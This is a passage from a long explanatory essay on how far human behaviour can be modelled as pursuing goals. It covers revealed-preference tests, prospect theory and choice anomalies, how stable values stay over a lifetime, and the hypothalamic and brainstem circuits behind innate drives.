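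MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is always zero for an outcome the system can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed toward such an outcome, such as getting cheese that isn't there. This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence of a goal, since zero then means only that the behaviour provides none. But their example does show that the measure can miss goals pursued through false beliefs. People who dance for rain want rain, and an observer who knows this can predict that they will dance in a drought. They still score zero with respect to rain because dancing doesn't affect the weather. To do better, the modeller would have to use what the dancers believe their actions cause instead of what those actions really cause.

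Another objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want it now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can separate such goals in general, but experiments can help answer several of the questions they raise. A researcher can replace the cheese with another food, or delay the meal, and see whether the mouse still comes. She can't test every possible goal, but to predict the mouse's behaviour, she only needs to separate goals that would lead it to act differently in the situations she cares about.

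They then add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may be reasoning about B in the same way. The causal model now contains a cycle, and MacDermott and colleagues' method only works on models without cycles. Game theorists can sometimes break the problem into smaller games, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes it very hard in practice to measure the goals of a market with millions of traders. The market may still have goals to measure, since many well-defined quantities are too hard to compute.

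Researchers could test a goal model by looking inside a system instead of watching its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can implement the same goal in many different ways, though they allow that the classifier may have been unsuitable. One experiment with two artificial tasks can't rule out better methods. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brains track progress through a task without having to represent its goal explicitly. If that is common, a search for a representation of cheese in a mouse's brain could fail even if the mouse reliably finds cheese.

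### Whether a relative measure is enough

Every score for goal-directedness depends on the modeller's choices. In that respect, Rajcic and Søgaard are right to conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and Orseau and colleagues call their own measure subjective. But two researchers who agree on the possible goals, the rival explanation and the record of behaviour will calculate the same score.

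Equally reasonable modelling choices can seem to produce opposite verdicts. The triangle that changed direction counts as a device if agents must have one goal, but as an agent if they may have several. In this case the data helped to decide between the choices, because the model with changing goals made the behaviour far more probable than either alternative did. Data cannot settle every such choice. The observer still has to think of a good model before the data can support it, and the factor of two in Orseau and colleagues' penalty was not based on data.

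Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises. But researchers would still have to decide which patterns in the simulation count as goal-directed, so they would face the same choices. A measure relative to a stated model is therefore enough to test whether treating a person or a society as pursuing a goal improves predictions, though it can't establish that a goal is the only correct description.

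### A checklist for judging the evidence

These tests suggest how to apply the standard for an adequate model in practice:

1. **New cases:** Look for situations where the goal and a habit predict different actions, as when the cheese changes sides.
2. **Simplicity:** Count the goal's exceptions, and the beliefs that go with it, as part of its description, and measure the rival description in the same way.
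3. **Period:** State how often the goal may change, and count each change against the model.
4. **Rival model:** MEG compares the goal only with random guessing, which many habits would also beat. Better rivals are a person's habits and, for a group, the separate goals of its members.

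## How consistent people's choices are, from day to day and over a lifetime

Economists have tested goal models of people for decades, mostly by checking whether people's purchases are consistent with each other. They can't observe a shopper's preferences directly, so they infer them from her choices, a method called revealed preference. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Economists then check whether one utility function could fit all the preferences she reveals on different days.

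### Choices that no utility function can produce

Suppose the doctor, who now paints, spends €100 a month on paint and canvases. Between March and April, the price of paint doubles and the price of canvases halves.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a tube of paint | €5 | €10 |
| Price of a canvas | €10 | €5 |
| What she buys | 4 tubes, 8 canvases | 9 tubes, 2 canvases |
| What she spends | €100 | €100 |
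| What the other month's basket would have cost | €65 | €80 |

She chose a different basket each month, though she could have bought April's basket in March with €35 left over, and March's basket in April with €20 left over. If she always prefers more paint and canvas to less, no single utility function can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

Here the function may depend only on what she takes home, must be the same in both months, and must rank having more above having less. Without such restrictions she could never fail the test, as Shah's argument showed.

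Contradictions like hers can also run through a longer chain, in which someone reveals a preference for basket A over B, B over C, and C over A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits a record of purchases if and only if the record contains no such cycle, short or long. Economists call the absence of cycles the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) treats it as the essence of utility maximization.

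One careless purchase is enough to fail the test, so Afriat also devised a score for near misses, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, an economist shrinks every budget by the same proportion and finds the largest fraction of the real budgets at which no contradiction remains. If the doctor's April budget counts as only €80, March's basket would have used all of it, so her April choice no longer shows that she strictly prefers April's basket. Her March choice still shows that she strictly prefers March's, because April's cost only €65 then, but a contradiction requires both preferences. Her score is therefore 0.80. This means that some fixed utility function rates each basket she bought above everything that would have cost less than 80 per cent as much. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out a small flaw in the index: when another basket costs exactly as much as the chosen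 one, someone can score a perfect 1 and still fail the strict test.

A score of 0.80 doesn't show that she made a mistake. She may have miscounted her tubes, or she may have started a large painting in April that needed more paint. In the second case, her choices matched what she wanted at the time, but what she wanted had changed.

### A Dutch panel and a Chinese supermarket

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave this test to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. A computer then picked one account, with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, just as the prices of paint and canvas did. At the end, the computer chose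 one round, and the participant earned 25 cents for each point that counted in it.

The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones, but fewer than a quarter of the real participants avoided contradictions entirely. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier version with 50 rounds.

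A participant can score highly and still make poor choices. One who put everything in the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, because her choices would be consistent with caring only about blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing the other account. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's record with a copy in which the colours were swapped, since a sensible participant should be indifferent between the colours. The average score for the combined records fell to 0.733.

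Participants who scored one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education and occupation. Also allowing for the household's income in earlier years hardly changed this. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions in many parts of life. The correlation is some evidence for this, but something else could make people both wealthy and careful with points.

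A larger set of everyday choices gives a reason to doubt that choosing consistently is a single ability. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used two years of records of what each customer paid for meat and vegetables, and invited the same people to play a version of the two-account game. The average consistency score was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the game, and random choices would rarely have produced scores above 0.9 in either. But customers' scores in the game were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket.

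Even within the supermarket, a customer's score in one pair of years was only weakly correlated with her score in another (between 0.11 and 0.19). The correlations rose when Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about people's tastes, so part of the instability may come from how consistency was measured. They also found that the season, the time of day and discounts affected how consistently people shopped. Their results support the view that people are roughly consistent most of the time, but suggest that consistency depends as much on the situation as on the person.

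Neither result shows that people are maximizing anything. A shopper who always spends 60 per cent of her food money on meat out of habit would score a perfect 1, because maximizing a well-known utility function produces the same pattern. Chen and colleagues cite research by Geoffroy de Clippel and others in which participants whose choices looked like utility maximization were often following simple rules. A good goal model and a good habit model can make the same predictions over the range of prices found in a supermarket.

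People also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. In the 1990s the economists John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 choices between gambles on two separate days, and about a quarter of the answers changed. If everyone has a true preference but slips at the same rate on every question, a slip rate of about 15 per cent would produce this, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25. An observer who knew each person's tastes perfectly would still mispredict about one answer in seven. Random slips limit how well any model can predict, but only systematic departures from a model's predictions are evidence for a rival.

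### Departures that a richer utility model can absorb

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Four out of five took the certain amount. When the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, about two thirds preferred the chance of 4,000. The second choice only divides the probabilities in the first by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility must choose the same way in both. If u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), then 0.25 × u(3,000) is greater than 0.2 × u(4,000). These answers therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

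Kahneman and Tversky explained them with prospect theory. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They also treat probabilities as if they were different numbers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, express this with a weighting function:

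$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

When they fitted it to Swiss students' answers, they got δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525. With these values, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 10 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance as only about 70 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is then worth about 0.51 × 4,000 ≈ 2,000, less than a certain 3,000. But a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth about 780, more than a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, which is worth about 660. These values therefore reproduce the switch, even though they were fitted to different people's choices.

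A person who follows prospect theory with a fixed reference point ranks every gamble by a single number, so her preferences are complete and transitive even though they violate independence. A goal model can therefore describe her if it doesn't require her to weight outcomes by their real probabilities.

Loss aversion is harder to fit into a utility function when the reference point moves. Kahneman and two economists, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, gave coffee mugs to a random half of the students in a class and let them trade. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay less than $3. A utility function that includes what a person already has can explain this, but the modeller then needs a rule for when something starts to count as hers. Without one, as Choi and colleagues point out, her choices may fail the revealed preference test if the reference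 point shifts between them. The size of the effect is also disputed. The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later found that the gap could disappear when they explained the pricing procedure carefully and gave people practice.

People's impatience also changes with distance. Thaler once asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The typical answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. They wanted a third more for waiting one month, but moving the payment from one year away to ten only doubled it, which works out at about 8 per cent a year. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a formula in which an amount A, delayed by D days, has a present value of

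$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where k measures impatience. Suppose a man with a k of 0.05 can have €50 today or €60 in five days. The €60 is worth 60 ÷ 1.25 = €48 to him, so he takes the €50. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth €20 and about €21.80, and he plans to wait for the €60. A month later he will abandon the plan. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein observed this switch in almost all of the 36 participants in experiments with real rewards.

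A utility function can describe what he wants on any one day, including how much he discounts each future date. The function must change from day to day, because otherwise he would keep to his plan. The rule that generates each day's function stays fixed, so an observer who knows k can predict when he will change his mind. The model predicts well, but it describes a series of agents who disagree rather than one with a settled goal. Some of the evidence may have a simpler explanation, since someone who is short of cash this week has a reason to take money early. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that such pressures distort experiments on patience.

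### Departures that it cannot absorb

Other departures depend on how an experimenter words the question. In a 1981 study, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme and that there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option. The outcomes are the same, so any utility function that depends on how many people live must rank the programmes the same way in both versions. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", in which case the two versions differ.

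Preference reversals don't depend on an ambiguous sentence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered them around 1970 with pairs of bets such as these, which the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used later:

- **The safe bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- **The long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

When people choose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth about $3.85 on average, many choose the safe bet. But when an experimenter asks for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet, but would sell it for $3.75 and the long shot for $6. She values each bet as much as its selling price, and she prefers $6 to $3.75, so she should prefer the long shot. Grether and Plott suspected that psychologists had been careless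 about incentives and set out to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted when they paid participants real money.

People's choices also depend on what other options are available. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022) studied choices in which adding a third gamble systematically changed people's preference between the original two. A model based on where people looked could describe this change, because people divided their attention differently when the third gamble was present. A function that assigns each gamble a fixed number would rank the original two in the same order with or without the third.

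A utility function could be made to fit these choices by including the wording of the question, the method of answering and the rejected options in the description of the outcome, but that function wouldn't help predict how people answer a new wording. A model of attention, or of how people settle on a price, can make some predictions, so it is the better model of these departures from consistency even though it isn't about goals.

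### How much of the predictable variation goal models capture

A list of anomalies doesn't reveal how much they matter, because experimenters looked for the questions on which the theory fails. Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure that they call completeness, published in its final form as *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). It compares the error of a model with the error of a naive guess and with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

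$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

Fudenberg and colleagues applied their method to 179 students in Zurich, who had considered 50 two-outcome gambles. For each gamble, students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to it. The naive guess was the gamble's average payoff. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer from the average of other answers about the same gamble.

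| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble's average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| The average answer about the same gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory achieved 36.43 of a possible 38.23 points of improvement over the naive guess, while expected utility achieved only 4.14, or 11 per cent. That percentage measures what expected utility adds to the naive guess, not how much of the students' behaviour goals explain, because the naive guess is itself a goal model. It treats the students as wanting as much money as possible on average. Expected utility could change that model only by making each extra franc count for more or less than the last, and in the best fit each franc counted almost the same. Most of the improvement it missed came from how the students treated probabilities.

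Even the best prediction had 63 per cent of the naive error, because every rule in the table gives the same answer for every student. A completeness of 95 per cent therefore means that there is hardly anything left to learn from the gambles alone. A modeller who also knew something about each student could predict their choices more accurately. Fudenberg and colleagues add that all 50 gambles had just two outcomes, and that the score might be different for more complicated ones.

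Prospect theory may also do well partly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested this in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* by generating artificial answers that obeyed only basic rules, such as placing a higher value on a gamble that is better in every way. Prospect theory fitted these answers rather well too. A stricter theory, in which people dislike being disappointed, ruled out many more patterns but was only 27 per cent complete on the real data. The curve in prospect theory's probability weights greatly improved the fit to real people's answers relative to the flexibility it added, so it probably captures something true. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a penalty for flexibility into completeness itself, by lowering a theory's score if many of its possible settings would predict badly.

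Goal models do well on a different kind of problem when they allow for limited thinking. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people play a game for the first time when each player has three possible moves. One model assumes that some players move at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others think further ahead. In practice, it predicted that people would choose the best reply to a random opponent. That prediction was 68 per cent complete on one large set of games, and 97 per cent complete on games where that reply was clearly better than the alternatives. People seem to pursue the higher payoff here without thinking hard about what the other player will do.

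### Theories found by machine learning

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson and colleagues looked for better theories with a much larger data set, which they collected by presenting thousands of pairs of gambles to online workers. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), the data contain more than a million decisions. In one question, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, machine A had a 95 per cent chance of paying $26 and otherwise cost the player $1, while machine B had a 95 per cent chance of paying $21 and otherwise paid $23. Machine A pays $3.55 more on average, but the player can't lose money on machine B.

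Economists usually assume a simple curve for the utility of money. Peterson and colleagues instead let a neural network find whatever curve best predicted people's choices, so that if expected utility failed, a badly chosen curve could not be the reason. They did the same for prospect theory and then relaxed its assumptions step by step. They rediscovered several older theories and found a more accurate one, Mixture of Theories, in which people may value money and probabilities differently from one pair of gambles to the next.

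Later researchers have used the data to study the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), a program that searched possible formulas rediscovered expected utility at a complexity of 14 and prospect theory at 30, on a scale where longer formulas score higher. Its version of prospect theory predicted people's preferences with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.33 per cent for the version with neural networks. A short formula can therefore predict preferences as well as a very flexible one. The 2024 work on anomalies used a network trained on the same data to identify new sets of gambles on which people's typical choices would contradict every utility function that rates more money above less.

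Theories about what people want remain useful despite this. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes one competition to predict people's choices between gambles, in which every entry but one drew on behavioural theories. The baseline model, BEAST, drops the assumptions of both expected utility and prospect theory, but it still assumes that people respond to average payoffs and to their chance of regretting the choice.

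An average over thousands of people may also describe few of them well. *To each their own theory* compared more than 20 theories on each of 300 people. Almost every theory was the best fit for somebody, though Mixture of Theories explained the most overall. Two people may therefore need different goal models, and a third model may fit the population they belong to.

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model meant to predict people's choices without starting from a theory of how they choose. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants, written out as text. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than specialized psychological models did. Binz and colleagues regard it as a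 candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes them as inferring that Centaur's underlying mechanisms resemble people's because its behaviour does.

Critics reject that inference. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people decide. A system of this kind could probably learn any sufficiently regular data, including data that have nothing to do with minds. Prospect theory has also been criticised as too flexible, but Centaur is far more flexible.

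Centaur is also too complex to be a fair rival to a goal model, since it has 70 billion numbers. It is more useful as a ceiling, like the average answers in the Zurich table. If a model with two or three numbers predicts almost as well as Centaur, it is missing little, and if it predicts much worse, there is some regularity left to find. But both kinds of model were tested on short tasks in which the experimenters had decided what was at stake, so the results don't show whether the doctor will want the same things in ten years.

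### Values over years and decades

Psychologists who study change over longer periods usually ask about values, such as security, achievement, independence or helping others. They can measure stability in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may ask whether the people who care most about helping others at 25 are still the ones who care most at 35, or whether one person still ranks helping others above achievement. If the doctor and all her friends came to care less about their careers, she could still be among those who care most, even though the order of her own priorities had changed.

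Most research finds a good deal of stability. Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 young adults for eight years, a period in which many people finish their studies, start work and marry. They found "substantial stability" in basic values, according to *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*. In 2021, Olivia Atherton and colleagues reported on the life goals of 251 people whom researchers had followed from university to about the age of 40. Those who valued a goal more than other people did at university tended to still do so two decades later, although most goals became less important on average.

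This kind of stability allows more change than it may seem to. Suppose people's scores for helping others at 25 and at 35 have a correlation of 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half at 25 has about a 70 per cent chance of being in the top half at 35, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated. Nearly one in three people who started in the top half would therefore have moved to the bottom half.

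The evidence is also limited. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found only a handful of studies that had followed adults over time, most of them for three years or less. Other studies compare people of different ages at a single point in time. Older people care more about tradition and security in these comparisons, but they also grew up in a different period, so age may not be the cause. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* noted that researchers widely assumed values were stable after youth, although the evidence was scarce and largely inconclusive.

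People's predictions of how much they will change may be unreliable. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people who looked back reported more change than people ten years younger expected. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. In one part of the study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to now see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

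The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. The effect also isn't universal. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change in their values than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about the same amount. The British also felt that their past selves were further away, which may have led them to assume they had changed more.

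*Personality traits are less stable than people think* avoids part of this problem by comparing people's beliefs about change with studies that tracked it. People underestimated change in the main personality traits in at least 90 per cent of typical comparisons, but in only 14 to 36 per cent for questions of self and identity. The illusion is therefore well supported for personality, but people may not be equally wrong about their goals.

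How long a fixed-goal model stays useful depends on how specific the goal is. Tastes for meat and vegetables were steady enough that one utility function, allowing for some error, could fit most of a shopper's purchases over two years. Broad values often last a decade or more, but they predict less. If the doctor valued independence and helping others at 25, she probably still did at 35, but she could have acted on both values by staying at the hospital, opening her own practice or teaching children to paint.

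A modeller can also judge how long a model of someone's goals will stay reliable by looking at what happens to the person, rather than by picking a number of years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three likely sources of change in adults: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical decline with age, and events such as leaving school, marrying, becoming a parent or retiring. Paul thinks people can't evaluate some of these experiences in advance. A model of the doctor's goals should be more reliable across five uneventful years than across the year in which she has a child. After such an event, a friend who wants to keep predicting her choices should ask her again what she wants, instead of relying on what she once expected to want.

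## What the brainstem and hypothalamus contribute to human goals

The argument for the mixed view rests partly on the claim that people inherit drives, such as hunger and fear, that keep giving them the same aims whatever else they come to want. An innate drive is an inherited brain mechanism that makes some states rewarding or unpleasant without any learning. If everything the doctor has ever wanted comes from a few such drives, she may have wanted the same things from medicine and from painting, and the stable utility function in the optimizer model would have a physical basis. Whether this follows depends on what the drives do and on how a liking for sugar or company turns into a plan.

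### Where the drives are

Hunger, thirst and mating depend heavily on the hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure that sits above the brainstem and belongs to the forebrain. The term "hindbrain drives" is therefore inaccurate for most of the drives it refers to, since the hindbrain consists of the medulla, the pons and the cerebellum.

| Part | In the hindbrain? | In the brainstem? | Some of what it does |
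|---|---|---|---|
| Medulla | Yes | Yes | Controls breathing, swallowing and vomiting, and receives signals from the taste buds |
| Pons | Yes | Yes | Helps to control sleep, breathing and the muscles of the face |
| Cerebellum | Yes | No | Coordinates movements and improves them with practice |
| Midbrain | No | Yes | Turns the eyes and head toward things, triggers escape, and contains most of the brain's dopamine cells |
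| Hypothalamus | No | No | Regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, mating and aggression |

The cerebellum makes up most of the hindbrain and is mainly an organ of learning. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* points out that it expanded in parallel with the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet usually associated with thought. The cerebellum is therefore not an evolutionary relic.

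The rest of the hindbrain affects what people want. The weight-loss drug semaglutide imitates a gut hormone that has receptors in the medulla and the hypothalamus. In a 2021 trial with 1,961 adults, those who took it lost about 15 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent for those on a placebo. Many users say they think about food less.

### Why neuroscientists reject the "reptile brain"

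The idea that human drives live in an ancient core comes largely from the theory of the triune brain, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. He described three brains that evolved one after another: a reptilian brain for movement and basic life functions, a limbic system for emotion that came with the early mammals, and a neocortex for reasoning that is largest in humans. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the theory famous.

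In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen argue that evolution did not add new brain parts on top of old ones, and that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems have long agreed on this. Most psychologists were unaware of that agreement. Of 14 introductory textbooks that discussed the evolution of the brain, 86 per cent made at least one mistake of this kind. Salon brought the paper to a wider public in *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020).

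Lampreys are some of the best evidence against the idea that the brain evolved in layers. The ancestors of these jawless fish split from ours about half a billion years ago, long before reptiles existed. *Neuroscience needs evolution* (Cisek and Hayden, 2022) describes research showing that lampreys and mammals share the same basic brain plan, including a region that may correspond to the neocortex. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) compares the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with different proportions, not a new organ added to one.

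The supposed layers don't work separately either. According to Steffen and colleagues, activity changes in the amygdala, cortex and brainstem together during an emotional reaction. The hippocampus, which MacLean assigned to the emotional layer, is mainly important for memory.

Quanta Magazine's *Gene Expression in Neurons Solves a Brain Evolution Puzzle* (2023) complicates the critique. It reports research led by the biologist Maria Antonietta Tosches suggesting that the neocortex consists of new types of neurons with no precedent in ancestral animals. If so, mammals did gain something new, and the neocortex is less closely linked to any region of the lamprey's brain than some biologists believe. This doesn't vindicate MacLean, because the same group found that apparently ancient regions also keep acquiring new types of cells. The human brainstem even contains clusters of neurons that anatomists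 have not seen in other species.

Despite the critique, some of the circuits behind the drives are old. Even the amphioxus, a small filter-feeding animal whose ancestors split from ours more than 600 million years ago, has many of the hypothalamic systems found in vertebrates, so researchers can learn something about human hunger from experiments on rats and mice. It may also be useful to divide the brain into parts that work much the same from birth and parts that have to learn, as long as nobody assumes that the first kind is older.

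### Three experiments on rats and mice

In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut through the brains of rats just above the midbrain, disconnecting the whole forebrain, including the hypothalamus, from the brainstem. They fed the rats by tube to keep them alive and squirted solutions into their mouths. When the solution was sweet, the rats stuck out their tongues, licked and swallowed, as normal rats do. When it was bitter, they gaped, shook their heads and let it run out.

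The same rats also swallowed food when they had gone without it and rejected it when they were full. But they never went looking for food, and would have starved even with food beside them. They also couldn't learn to avoid a new taste when Grill and Norgren made them ill after it. They kept swallowing it, while normal rats given the same treatment rejected it. The brainstem can therefore control whether food already in the mouth is accepted, and adjust this to the body's needs, but searching for food requires something in the forebrain. The experiment doesn't identify which part, because the cut disconnected the whole forebrain.

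The hypothalamus plays a large part in human goals. It contains neurons that produce agouti-related peptide (AgRP) and become active when an animal is short of food. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson made these neurons in mice sensitive to light and switched them on through an optical fibre. Mice that were already full began to eat voraciously within minutes. Activating as few as 800 neurons was enough, and the mice ate more when more neurons responded or the light flashed faster. The mice had no training, and they ate instead of drinking, so the stimulation did more than make them restless.

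The experiment shows that activity in these neurons is enough to start a meal, but not that hunger depends on them alone. Serge Luquet and colleagues had found in 2005 that adult mice stopped eating if they lost the neurons, but mice that lost them soon after birth grew up to eat almost normally, evidently because other circuits had taken over.

Later research distinguishes the need for food from the motivation to act on that need. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* compares models of the two with recordings from mice, and finds that AgRP neurons track need, while neurons in a neighbouring area that respond to leptin, a hormone from body fat, track motivation. *Lateral hypothalamic leptin receptor neurons drive hunger-gated food-seeking and consummatory behaviours* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had already linked the leptin-responsive neurons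 to seeking and eating food in hungry male mice.

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested whether a drive can change what an animal wants without any new experience. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage, and then a 9 per cent salt solution, far saltier than seawater, squirted into the rat's mouth. A different lever came before sugar water. The rats soon approached the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever.

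Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that made them sodium-deficient, which they had never been before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, even though all their memories of strong salt were bad. No salt came with the lever, so they had not learned that salt now tasted good.

A model that gives the lever a value based on past rewards would have predicted that the rats would stay away from it. The rats must have combined their knowledge that the lever signals salt with an inherited response to a lack of sodium. Their want reversed overnight, although the rule that turns a bodily state into a want stayed the same.

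### From a slice of cake to a plan

None of these animals made the kind of plan people make, such as saving for a house. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and last revised in 2026, gives one of the more detailed accounts of how drives could lead to such plans. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine how it works. It triggers some actions directly and sends the Learning Subsystem the reward signals it learns from. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may learn in similar ways, but their Steering Subsystems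 reward different things, such as burying nuts for the squirrel and being respected by others for the person.

Byrnes admits that this sounds like MacLean, but he claims that both subsystems are as old as the vertebrates and have grown since. The division also explains why the brain processes sights and tastes twice. For example, mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird. Genes can't attach that reaction to the cortical neurons that represent birds, because each mouse's cortex learns its own representation, so a separate, cruder detector in the midbrain has to trigger the escape.

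The Steering Subsystem has no representation of a debt or a birthday, yet people work hard to pay off debts. Byrnes explains this by proposing that the learning part of the brain comes to predict the innate signals, and he uses a Swedish layer cake as an example.

Suppose a woman tries a particular cake for the first time. Signals from her tongue reach the medulla, where inherited circuits respond strongly to the sugar and fat. Other parts of her brain had predicted a weaker response, so they adjust, and from then on even thinking about eating that cake brings a prediction of reward. Thoughts that bring a prediction of reward tend to persist, while those that bring a prediction of something bad tend to give way to others. Daydreaming about the cake is slightly rewarding, but thinking about phoning the bakery is more rewarding because, in her experience, definite plans lead to cake more often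 than daydreams do. Her thoughts therefore drift from the daydream to the plan, and she phones. She now has an explicit goal of getting a slice of that cake, even though nothing in her inherited circuits refers to cakes or telephones.

Drives can also interfere with the plan. If she feels sick on the day she has to order, the thought of cake is unpleasant, although she knows she'll want it next week. She may order it anyway, perhaps because she likes to think of herself as organized.

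Much of this is Byrnes's own synthesis, and it is less well established than the experiments he draws on. The step from daydream to plan is the least certain, since nobody knows how the brain registers that one thought is closer to reality than another. People may also plan less than this account implies. Someone whose family ordered a cake for every birthday may order one just because her parents did. In that case, her drives explain why she enjoys the cake, but she got the goal of ordering it from other people.

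*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) supports the earlier claim that innate circuits adjust the reward signal. Dopamine helps animals learn which actions lead to rewards. Bacharach and colleagues found that AgRP neurons increase the dopamine response to food in hungry mice, and that their activity reduces the response to other rewards. The neurons increase the response to food by reducing inhibition of the dopamine cells, rather than by releasing dopamine themselves.

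### Reward as a return to balance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin described the link between need and reward mathematically in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In their model the body has a set point, or ideal level, for each thing it regulates. Drive measures how far the body is from that level, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. With one need and squared distance, this gives

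$$D(h) = (h^* - h)^2, \qquad r = D(h_{\text{before}}) - D(h_{\text{after}})$$

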